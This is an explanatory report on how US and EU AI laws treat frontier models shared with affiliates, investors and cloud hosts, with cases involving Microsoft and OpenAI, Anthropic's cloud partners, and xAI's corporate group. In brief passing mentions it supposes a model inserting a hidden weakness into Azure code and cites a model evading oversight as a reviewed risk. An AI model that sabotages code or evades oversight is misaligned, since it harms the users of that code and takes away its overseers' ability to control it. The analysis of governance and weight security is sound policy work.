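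A similar test of a larger model could still fall outside California's transparency rule. Suppose OpenAI gives Microsoft a model mainly for evaluation, and Microsoft makes it available to the public without permission. OpenAI could argue that it gave access for evaluation and therefore hasn't deployed the model. Microsoft released the model but didn't train it, so Microsoft doesn't have to publish a transparency report either. OpenAI's argument would be weaker if it knew about the test and let it continue.

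The October 2025 and April 2026 announcements don't mention the Deployment Safety Board, so it is unclear whether the board still reviews Microsoft's releases and, if so, whether it would review a model that Microsoft's staff use but customers can't.

### Whether Microsoft is an affiliate

Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and new investment had reduced this to about 25 percent by June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026). Both figures are "as converted", meaning they count investments that can turn into ordinary shares as if they already had. They measure economic ownership, not necessarily voting power.

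Microsoft accounts for OpenAI as a company it influences but does not control. Under the equity method, it records its share of OpenAI's profits or losses instead of adding OpenAI's whole business to its own accounts. The filing also calls OpenAI a "related party", but accounting rules apply that term to any equity-method investment, so it doesn't make OpenAI an affiliate under the state laws.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, is OpenAI's clearest affiliate because it appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them. In October 2025, after the restructuring, Microsoft owned slightly more of the business than the Foundation did, but Microsoft has no seat on the board and gave up its non-voting observer's place in 2024.

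Microsoft once had more power over OpenAI than it does now. GeekWire reports that Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, acknowledged at the Musk trial that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity and had effective approval rights over major transactions. Musk's lawyers argued that this amounted to control, and Wetter replied that Microsoft had never rejected a request.

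That reply doesn't prove much, because OpenAI may have avoided proposals it expected Microsoft to reject. Still, a veto over mergers or share sales only lets an investor block those decisions. It wouldn't let Microsoft order OpenAI to train a particular model, or decide who at OpenAI could use it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had already considered a similar question. It began looking at the partnership in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Microsoft had publicly backed his return. British merger law distinguishes three levels of power over another company: material influence over its policy, de facto control of that policy, and a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, which the authority may review.

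On 5 March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. It took into account OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing power. It therefore had no merger to review, but it cautioned that the decision didn't clear the partnership of competition concerns.

The decision doesn't bind an American court, but de facto control is close to the idea of control in the state laws' definition of an affiliate. Later changes have weakened the case that Microsoft controls OpenAI. Microsoft's stake has shrunk, it has lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft has also diversified by selling Anthropic's models and investing in Anthropic. On the evidence available, Microsoft is an influential investor but not an affiliate.

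A sister company like Waymo can argue that it belongs to the developer's group, but Microsoft can't, so it is a third party under either reading of California's law. Microsoft's position outside the group doesn't affect whether OpenAI meets the revenue threshold in the state laws, because OpenAI alone earns far more than $500 million a year.

New York's "acting in concert" wording is slightly more likely to cover Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2022 the companies had joint capability thresholds, a joint review board and an exclusive partnership, which would have been good evidence of concerted action. The evidence is weaker now that each may pursue AGI separately and Microsoft sells competing models. As long as OpenAI is privately held, New York's rules also require it to name Microsoft as an owner of at least 5 percent.

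In the EU, Microsoft and OpenAI are very unlikely to form one undertaking, so a national authority normally supervises a Copilot system that Microsoft builds on OpenAI's model.

### Which company's safety framework applies

Both companies have published frameworks for severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to deploy externally. It also tests agents deployed only internally, if they are significant and substantially advance the state of the art. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

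Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, has a similar list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. Microsoft looks for early signs of these capabilities in its most advanced models during training and before deployment. It repeats the check at least every six months to account for improvements from fine-tuning or new tools. If the signs are strong enough, a deeper assessment follows. Microsoft promises to pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk.

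OpenAI's framework clearly covers a model while OpenAI is developing it and preparing its release. It is less clear whether giving Microsoft an unreleased model counts as external deployment, though in ordinary language it does, because Microsoft is a separate company. The framework also requires a new review when deployment conditions change significantly, for instance when OpenAI allows fine-tuning or releases weights. Transferring weights to a company that may modify them resembles both.

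If OpenAI instead treated the transfer as an extension of its own internal use, it would have less to check, because its safeguards against malicious users mainly apply before external deployment. Microsoft has many engineers, and although they may be trustworthy, OpenAI doesn't hire them, vet them or monitor their accounts.

Microsoft's framework is the natural place to cover what happens next, but its scope is uncertain. "Microsoft's most advanced models" most obviously means models that Microsoft trains. It could also include an OpenAI model that Microsoft runs under its own name, especially if Microsoft has changed it. In its 2023 response to the UK government, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI for OpenAI's risk practices and relied on the joint board to review deployments. That division of responsibility worked only while the board reviewed Microsoft's releases.

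Microsoft may already be modifying OpenAI's models. On the April 2026 earnings call, Nadella told investors that Microsoft was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and reduce costs. He cited how Copilot searches a customer's documents in several steps and how its Researcher agent adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of a request. He didn't say whether Microsoft had retrained the models or only changed the software around them.

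| What happens to an OpenAI model | OpenAI's framework | Microsoft's framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests and uses it before release | Applies, though internal use triggers fewer safeguards | Does not apply |
| Microsoft runs the released model unchanged | Covers OpenAI's tests before release | Applies only if "Microsoft's" models include licensed ones |
| Microsoft fine-tunes it for Copilot | Covers the original; unclear for Microsoft's changes | Better case for applying, since the changes are Microsoft's |
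| Microsoft's staff use it before release | Should apply to the transfer, if that is an external deployment | Unclear, as for any licensed model |

Fine-tuning can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, so OpenAI's earlier tests may not apply to the version in Copilot. Some protections are also separate from the model's weights. For example, OpenAI can suspend a dangerous user of its own service, but only Microsoft can suspend someone who uses the model on Microsoft's computers.

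California's law doesn't clearly require either company to test the version Microsoft has changed, because each developer's framework covers the models it trained itself.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning for a product rarely takes nearly that much, so OpenAI would usually remain the only provider of the model, while Microsoft would be the provider of the system built on it.

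### An unreleased model used only on Microsoft's code

Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model in March 2027, using 5 × 10^26 operations, and plans to release it in June. In April it gives Microsoft the weights under the licence. Five thousand Microsoft engineers in the United States use the model to write and fix code for Windows and Azure. Microsoft doesn't change the weights, and no customer can use the model.

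Under California law, OpenAI has deployed the model to Microsoft, because Microsoft is a third party that can use and copy the model, and its main purpose in using it is to produce software. This applies even though the deployment looks internal to Microsoft, since only its own staff have access. OpenAI must publish its transparency report by the time the engineers get access, two months before the planned launch.

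Microsoft has not deployed the model as long as the engineers using it work for Microsoft Corporation itself. If it gives access to staff at its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn, it may be making the model available to third parties, but even then it would not have to publish a transparency report.

OpenAI might try to delay the report by calling the arrangement a test. That would be credible if fifty engineers spent their time looking for and reporting errors. It is much less credible for five thousand engineers whose code goes into Windows, even if OpenAI learns a lot from their feedback.

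The public would learn little from the report about how Microsoft uses the model. OpenAI need not cover that use in its confidential summaries to the state either, because the use is not OpenAI's own, and Microsoft does not have to submit summaries for a model it didn't train. If the model inserted a hidden weakness into Azure's code, OpenAI might have to report a critical safety incident, but Microsoft would first have to tell OpenAI about it.

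New York's law leads to the same result unless OpenAI can show that the two companies acted in concert. Microsoft would probably not welcome that argument, since it could make Microsoft jointly responsible for OpenAI's duties as a developer.

The EU's AI Act may not apply to the American engineers' work at first, because OpenAI hasn't supplied the model for use in the EU and the finished code is the output of a system in the United States. Once people in the EU use that code, Microsoft could become a deployer under Article 2(1)(c), although running Windows may not count as using the output of the AI system that helped write it.

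The case is clearer if Microsoft also gives the model to its engineers in Dublin. If OpenAI agreed to this, it has supplied the model for use in the EU, so it has placed the model on the market and is its provider. If Microsoft builds the model into a coding assistant under its own name, Microsoft is both the provider and the deployer of that system.

Hosting makes the moment of transfer hard to see. OpenAI may already store the weights in an Azure data centre, in which case no files need to move in April. Microsoft's engineers would only need permission to send requests to a model already on their company's machines. Under the state laws, that permission turns hosting into deployment, and an outsider would probably learn of it only from OpenAI's report.

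## Cloud companies that invest in Anthropic and host its models

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and supply much of its computing power. Microsoft has a smaller stake and also supplies computing power. No public document appears to give any of the three a licence like Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models. But unreleased versions of Claude are on cloud companies' machines, so Anthropic is a real example of the problem illustrated by the imaginary host D.

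### Shareholder, host and reseller

A cloud company can be a developer's shareholder, host and reseller at the same time. A reseller offers the finished model to its own cloud customers and keeps part of the price. None of these roles, by itself, lets the cloud company's engineers use a model before release.

Anthropic contracts directly with the customers it reaches through cloud platforms and pays each platform a fee, according to its share prospectus, quoted in Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). "Reseller" is therefore a slightly inexact term for the platforms. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the platforms bill the customers, deduct their fees and pass on the rest. Sales through the platforms brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

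Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the stakes from the final prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) summarises a filing from earlier that month, the source for the minimum computing payments.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
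| Stake after the share sale | 14.6%, without votes | 13.4%, without votes | Smaller; it agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and bought more shares in 2026 |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Competing models | Nova | Gemini | MAI |

Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares, but a contractual cap limits the conversion.

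Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers, so leaving a host it no longer trusts would be expensive. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to correct it. Whether a security failure would count is not public. The exhibits Anthropic filed in October include heavily redacted financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but the inventory in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists no cloud hosting contracts, where rules about who may access the weights would most naturally appear.

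Outsiders can't be sure who all the hosts are. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but only Akamai's filings identify the relationship. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, is another supplier.

### Why Amazon and Google are not affiliates

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes except where the law requires them. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by its seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google could double their stakes without gaining control, as long as the new shares had no votes either.

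Under the terms in the same filing, the non-voting shares generally become voting shares when sold to "an unaffiliated third party". The word "unaffiliated" would be unnecessary if an affiliate could never be a third party. Whether an affiliate can be one is in dispute under California's SB 53. The share terms show how easily a drafter can exclude affiliates, though they don't determine what the statute means.

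The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined both partnerships in 2024, before most of the present investments:

- Amazon and Anthropic: the authority decided in September 2024 that it had no merger to review, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too low. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- Alphabet and Anthropic: in November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, the lowest of the three levels in British merger law.

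The Amazon decision is weak evidence about today's relationship because Anthropic is now much larger, with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Google decision is more useful because even the material influence the authority later found in Microsoft's case fell short of control.

New York's register of developers might not list either investor. Anthropic went public six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, so the 50 percent ownership threshold should apply rather than the 5 percent one. Anthropic's securities filings still show their stakes.

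### Where the weights are before release

During training, the weights of a frontier model are spread over the memory of thousands of chips. The training software periodically saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint, so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. A developer that rents its computers therefore has both the working weights and the checkpoints in someone else's data centre from the start of training. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Anthropic was using Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Amazon-designed chips, to build and run Claude.

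When training ends, the developer copies the weights to inference servers, which load them into memory and answer requests. Anthropic engineers who use an unreleased model send requests to such servers. Anthropic manages its rented chips as "a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus that Rijo quotes, so work can move from one supplier to another. Several companies may therefore host a model before Anthropic releases it to customers.

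### Who holds the keys and who runs the software

Encryption protects model weights in storage and while they travel between machines. A stolen disk is useless without the key, so it matters who controls the key. The host can manage it alone. Alternatively, the customer can control a key that stays inside tamper-resistant hardware at the host and decide which programs may use it, or keep the key on its own premises. Anthropic does not appear to have published which arrangement it uses for unreleased models.

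None of these arrangements is enough once the model is running, because whoever controls the server that decrypts the weights may be able to read them.

If Anthropic rents plain servers, its own engineers install and run the software that loads the model and answers requests. The host provides the building, the power, the network and the software that separates one customer's machines from another's.

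Reselling arrangements can differ in who runs the model. Amazon sells access to Claude and other developers' models through its Bedrock service. Its documentation describes accounts that Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates, into which Amazon copies each developer's model and inference software, so Amazon runs its own working copy of Claude. The developers have no access to these accounts and therefore can't read customers' requests there. When Microsoft began offering Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation described the model as running on Anthropic's infrastructure, with Microsoft providing access and billing.

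### What a host's staff could reach

A technician who replaces a failed disk should find only encrypted files. On a badly designed cloud, an administrator of the layer beneath the customer's machines might be able to copy a server's memory while the model runs. Someone with physical access, time and the right equipment could attack the hardware directly.

Even without access to the weights, other staff can see how many chips Anthropic uses, where and for how long, which may reveal that a large training run is under way. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns investors that the cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that could help their competing work.

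Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights from administrators even while the model runs. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The developer's key service requires a signed measurement from the hardware of the software in that area, a step called attestation. It releases the key to the weights only if the measurement matches a version the developer has approved, so an administrator who alters the software to copy the weights out gets no key.

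The developer must still trust the hardware maker, which for Anthropic is sometimes the host, since Amazon and Google design many of the chips it rents. The hardware can also be vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between processor and memory. They extracted secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors.

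Better encryption affects who could steal a model, but it has little to do with who may use it. If Anthropic gave Amazon's engineers logins to an unreleased Claude model, they could use it without seeing the weights, so protecting the weights in hardware would not stop them. Amazon could also store every checkpoint without having any right to use the model.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

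The best official evidence on what cloud investors receive is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 the commission ordered Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reviewed contracts and internal documents that the companies submitted up to September 2024.

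At least two of the three partnerships in the study gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test or commercialise it. The published version hides which ones, but two of the three involved Anthropic, so at least one of Anthropic's investors must have had this kind of access. It may have been little more than the right to sell Claude on its platform, since that is also a way to commercialise a model.

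Some other findings concern "at least one" partnership, which could be Microsoft's with OpenAI:

- The developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud.
- The companies could place engineers in each other's teams. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge.
- The cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
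- The cloud company received advance notice of important decisions.

The first of these is the most relevant to unreleased models. As with Azure and OpenAI's models, it probably means that the cloud company's engineers receive a finished version before launch day. The study does not establish how early they receive it, or whether they may use the model for anything else.

The third case, training a competing model on Claude's answers, is ordinary use by an outsider rather than hosting. It would matter more if it involved an unreleased model, but the outputs may have come from models already on sale.

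The staff cautioned that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. Their evidence is more than two years old and predates Anthropic's current contracts with all three cloud companies. The study is good evidence that investors have bargained for technical access, but much weaker evidence about what Amazon or Google may do with an unreleased Claude model now.

### Whether a host's employee is an insider

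Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic promised that these models would be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups and "corporate espionage teams". The promise also applied to models in a partner's environment, and Anthropic had to document how it would meet the standard there.

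The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders with access, or the ability to request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. It didn't specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. Claude was available in many cloud regions, so he inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centres. He believed that a corporate espionage team could get physical access to the machines there and extract the weights without much difficulty if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered it. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and he thought it could not naturally be read as counting another company's employees as Anthropic's insiders.

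He thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk in the next year at about 6 percent. He objected because the policy promised protection against capable attackers, whether or not they had a good reason to attack.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky considered the threat outside the policy's scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, which could include some people at partner companies, though he did not believe there were thousands of them. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

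In his reply, Karnofsky associated sophisticated insiders with people who have authorised access to the weights. Most data-centre managers presumably have no such authorisation, so the exclusion for sophisticated insiders would not cover them, and Anthropic would still have promised to protect the weights against them. Karnofsky thought they would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but he wasn't confident of that.

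A commenter gave the best technical answer to Habryka by pointing to Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's servers, which Amazon designed so that even its most privileged staff cannot read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. This is good evidence that an administrator could not simply log in. It is less reassuring about attackers who physically open the machine, a kind of attack that TEE.fail had demonstrated the month before. It also does not fully answer the question for Bedrock, because Amazon itself operates the account that contains the model, though Amazon says its newer Bedrock software gives operators no access either.

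One step in Habryka's argument is also weak in Microsoft's case. Customers could buy Claude through Foundry, but Anthropic ran the model itself at the time, so its availability there didn't prove that the weights were in Microsoft's data centres.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a policy that relies more on published plans and regular risk reports and less on detailed advance promises. Karnofsky had already written in the exchange with Habryka that so much specific detail was unlikely to be a good idea. The dispute over the word makes little difference under California's SB 53, which requires a developer's framework to address unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights by "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers a host's employees either way.

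Even on Karnofsky's broad reading, being an insider for security purposes doesn't make someone part of the developer for other purposes. For example, a cloud engineer may be authorised to access a machine to repair it, but that doesn't permit the engineer to write software with the model or make them part of Anthropic.

### Amazon's custom OpenAI models

Amazon has a different arrangement with OpenAI. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and the rest if certain conditions are met. The two companies also announced that they would develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's customer-facing products, and that Amazon's teams would be able to adapt the models.

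Amazon's agreement with OpenAI goes further than anything the public documents show for Claude. Amazon may get OpenAI models that nobody else can buy, whereas its engineers can build with Claude through Bedrock much as outside customers can. The announcement of the OpenAI agreement doesn't specify whether Amazon receives the weights.

Under California's law, OpenAI deploys such a model when Amazon's product teams receive it for ordinary work, because Amazon is a third party that may use and modify it. If OpenAI has substantially modified an existing frontier model to make the custom version, it also has to publish a new transparency report. The law doesn't define "substantially", but a few small adjustments probably wouldn't qualify.

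Amazon is therefore likely to be an outsider with a right to use one developer's models, and mainly a host and reseller of the other's. Its size, shareholding and data centres are the same in both relationships, but the two developers permit Amazon's engineers to do different things.

### Whether hosting an unreleased model is deployment

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a frontier model on Amazon's machines in March and plans to release it in June. Until then, Amazon may do several things with it.

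| What happens | Has Anthropic deployed the model in California? | Whose use is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon stores checkpoints and keeps the training cluster running | No | Nobody's; the model is still in development |
| Amazon's servers run the model for Anthropic's staff | Probably not | Anthropic's internal use |
| Amazon installs a copy in Bedrock before launch | Arguable | Nobody's ordinary use yet |
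| Amazon's engineers write their own software with the model | Yes | Amazon's |
| An Amazon employee copies the weights without permission | No | A theft, whatever the employee does next |

When Amazon only hosts a model, it copies and runs the model as a service to Anthropic, like the imaginary host D. The internal use is Anthropic's, even though it takes place on Amazon's property. Hosting alone is therefore neither deployment nor internal use by the host.

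The Bedrock copy is a harder case because Amazon prepares it for its own business. Putting a model into Bedrock arguably combines it with other software, which is one of the acts in California's definition of "deploy". But Anthropic keeps the contracts with customers, and Amazon can't sell anything until launch day. If Amazon may only install and test the copy, the better view is that deployment begins when Amazon or its customers may use the model. On the opposite view, Anthropic would have to publish its transparency report when it hands over the copy, which would matter if that were months earlier rather than a few days.

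When Amazon only hosts the model, it is probably not a deployer under the EU's AI Act either. If Anthropic's staff in Dublin use the model for ordinary work, the rules on a company's own use apply to Anthropic, wherever the servers are.

This leaves the host with very few duties, although it may be the company best placed to notice a theft. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an Amazon employee copied an unreleased model and nobody had yet been hurt, the law would not require Amazon to tell the state, and Anthropic would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

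## xAI, X, SpaceX and Tesla: when a merger turns a customer into an affiliate

Amazon and Google remained separate from Anthropic even as their stakes in it grew. But two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X and the rocket maker SpaceX, joined the same corporate group as xAI, which develops the Grok models. X and SpaceX used Grok before and after the mergers. Tesla, Musk's car company, also uses Grok but is still separate from the group.

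### Two mergers and an investment

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, five months after he bought Twitter, which he renamed X. X offered Grok to its paying subscribers, and xAI used X users' posts as training data. On 28 March 2025 the two companies combined in an all-stock deal. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion (Fortune, 2025). Both became wholly owned subsidiaries of a new parent, X.AI Holdings, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*.

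SpaceX was using Grok to help answer questions from Starlink internet customers when it bought X.AI Holdings on 2 February 2026. The deal reportedly valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion (PrivSource's *xAI Acquires X (formerly Twitter)* (2025)). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June.

Tesla agreed on 16 January to invest about $2 billion in X.AI Holdings. SpaceX bought X.AI Holdings before Tesla completed the investment, so on 12 March Tesla received SpaceX shares instead. The shares amount to less than 1 percent of SpaceX.

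| Company | Before March 2025 | After xAI and X combined | After SpaceX bought xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Separate company offering Grok; probably an affiliate through Musk | xAI's sister company | Still a sister company, now within SpaceX |
| SpaceX | Separate company; probably an affiliate through Musk | The same, and a customer | xAI's ultimate parent |
| Tesla | Supplier; an affiliate only if Musk controls it | Also a customer from July 2025 | Also a small shareholder in SpaceX; still an affiliate only if Musk controls it |

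X and SpaceX were probably affiliates of xAI before either merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as deals "between entities under common control". In American accounting, this usually means one person holds more than half the votes in each company. The state laws define an affiliate in similar words, and the person in control does not have to be a company.

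Even after the mergers, the developer seems to be a separate company from its parent, SpaceX, and may also be separate from X. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says SpaceXAI is only a trading name of XAI LLC. A month later, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which EU law requires, named SpacexAI LLC as the provider.

Whether the mergers made X part of the developer's organisation depends on the test. Under a strict legal-entity test, X was a third party in 2024 and still is. Under a common-control test that counts an individual owner, X was already part of the organisation in 2024. X's position changed only under a test based on a corporate group with one parent company, which is probably what most people mean by "the organisation". SpaceX could also change the result of the legal-entity test by merging X's company into the developer's, without having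 to change anything on the platform.

### Grok reads and ranks posts on X

In October 2025 Musk wrote that Grok would read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day, to recommend content to users. In January 2026 xAI published code for the system that fills X's main feed. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from elsewhere on X. A model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions, such as liking a post, replying to it or blocking its author. The system combines the estimates into a score:

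score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Actions that suggest the user dislikes a post have negative weights. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed.

The published ranking model adapts the design of Grok-1, an older model. It is not the Grok chatbot, and it is probably far too small and specialised to be a frontier model. A full Grok model used to read posts for X, however, could be a frontier model.

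Either use affects far more people than the chatbot does. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had about 550 million monthly users in early 2026, who wrote 350 million posts a day. Only about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features, so most people whose feeds depend on the ranking may never send Grok a request.

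Suppose xAI trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and only X uses it, to read and rank posts. If X is a third party, xAI has deployed the model under California's law and must publish a transparency report. The use is internal if affiliates don't count as third parties, or if SpaceX merges xAI and X into one company. X's users don't affect whether the use is internal, because they receive only the model's results.

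Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model used in X's feed would probably count as placed on the market whether X is xAI's customer or its affiliate, because the model is essential to the feed and the feed is a service for third parties.

So far the question has been mostly theoretical, because xAI usually sells its main models to the public and owes a transparency report anyway. With Grok 4.5, outside customers even came first. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reports the launch on 8 July 2026. The model card, dated 14 July, lists channels such as xAI's API and add-ins for Microsoft Office, and mentions plans to add the model to X later. (xAI may have published the information for California's transparency report elsewhere before the card.)

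### Ownership and use do not always match

Some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). Even some xAI staff used Anthropic's Claude for coding. An affiliate may therefore make little use of a model that an outside company relies on heavily.

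Cursor, a start-up that makes coding software, worked closely with xAI before joining the group. Quartz (2026) reports that Cursor helped to train Grok 4.5 while SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of the start-up was still pending. The training also used anonymised data from Cursor's customers.

Until the purchase closed, Cursor was a third party on almost any reading. The state laws' exception for developing a model would cover its engineers while they helped with training, but not if they used an unreleased Grok to write Cursor's own software. Once the purchase closed, xAI could argue that such use was internal.

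### Whether Musk controls Tesla

Tesla has offered Grok as a voice assistant in its newer cars since July 2025, but it is a small customer. SpaceX reports that in 2025 xAI earned $2 million from Tesla and bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, which Tesla describes as mainly Megapack batteries.

Tesla is xAI's affiliate if Musk controls both companies. California's law doesn't define control. A court would probably borrow from US securities rules, which define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means.

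Musk clearly controls SpaceX. He had 85 percent of the votes before it sold shares to the public (Fortune (2026)) and 84 percent in November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Four kinds of evidence bear on whether he also controls Tesla:

- **Votes.** Musk has about 20 percent, so the other shareholders can outvote him. His 2025 pay award could eventually add shares equal to about 11 percent of those outstanding. That might give him control without any merger.
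- **Board.** Tesla has nine directors, and its board considers all of them independent except Musk and his brother. But stock-exchange rules on independence mostly concern a director's ties to the company, and a director who passes them may still defer to Musk.
- **Contracts.** Tesla's audit committee must approve deals with Musk's other companies above $120,000. Tesla and SpaceX also plan joint projects, including a chip factory called Terafab, but in May 2026 these had no binding terms, according to Electrek (2026). No public contract appears to let SpaceX direct Tesla.
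- **Management.** Musk is chief executive of both companies and directs Tesla's daily work. This alone can't be enough, because the board can dismiss him. Otherwise every chief executive would control the company that employs them.

A Delaware judge ruled in 2024 that Musk had controlled Tesla when it approved his 2018 pay award, although he held about 22 percent of the shares at the time. She relied on his influence as a founder and his close ties to directors. The state's supreme court restored the award in December 2025 because it disagreed with the remedy. The 2024 ruling shows that holding 20 percent of the votes doesn't rule out control, but it concerned one transaction, and Tesla has since moved its legal home to Texas.

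Tesla's investment in xAI also suggests that Musk has a lot of influence. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on an advisory proposal to invest. More shares voted for it than against, but so many abstained that it fell short of a majority. The board decided to invest two months later.

Tesla probably isn't an affiliate of xAI, though this is a closer call than whether Microsoft is an affiliate of OpenAI. Musk has great influence over Tesla, but its other shareholders and independent directors can still refuse him. On this view, if xAI gave Tesla's engineers access to an unreleased Grok model for ordinary work, that would count as deploying it.

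A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would settle the question. In October 2026 Musk said both companies had formed committees of independent directors to discuss one (CBS News, *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge*, 2026). Neither company's November filing gave agreed terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). Pritchard's *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (2026) reports that by the end of that month the Wall Street Journal expected a possible agreement before the new year.

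The approval rules also bear on whether Musk controls each company today. The deal needs his approval at SpaceX, but at Tesla it needs the votes of half of all shares, far more than he has. If it goes through, Tesla's engineers will immediately become employees of an affiliate, even if they do the same work with the same model.

### What xAI's framework covers

xAI's published framework for severe risks used to address internal use directly. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) promised to review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, "before extensive rollout" inside the company. It also listed the share of xAI's code written by its own models among the figures it might publish.

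The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits both passages. In it, xAI (2026) promises more generally to go ahead with the development, sale "and/or the use of the model" only if the risks are acceptable. "Use" should include internal use, but a promise this general only weakly addresses California's rule on reviews before extensive internal use.

The June framework is xAI LLC's policy and doesn't mention SpaceX, Tesla or affiliates, although SpaceX had owned xAI for nearly five months. A change in the model's use or its "integrations into xAI's systems" may trigger new tests if it materially increases risk. Read literally, "xAI's systems" doesn't include X's feed or Tesla's cars. The framework also allows xAI to reserve a model's full functionality for "trusted parties, partners, and government agencies", but doesn't specify whether a sister company counts as one.

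Under the framework, xAI watches public comments on X for signs that a model is causing harm. This works for a chatbot whose answers people can see and criticise, but less well for a model that ranks posts, because users see the posts but not why the model chose them.

### How a merger can remove a disclosure duty

Suppose Tesla and SpaceX merge on 1 May 2027, and xAI plans to release a new Grok model in July. If Tesla's engineers start using the model for car software in April, xAI must publish its transparency report in April. If they start in May, xAI can argue that Tesla is inside the group and wait until July to publish. The merger may remove the duty to publish a report for every later model that stays within the group, but it doesn't cancel a report that was already due.

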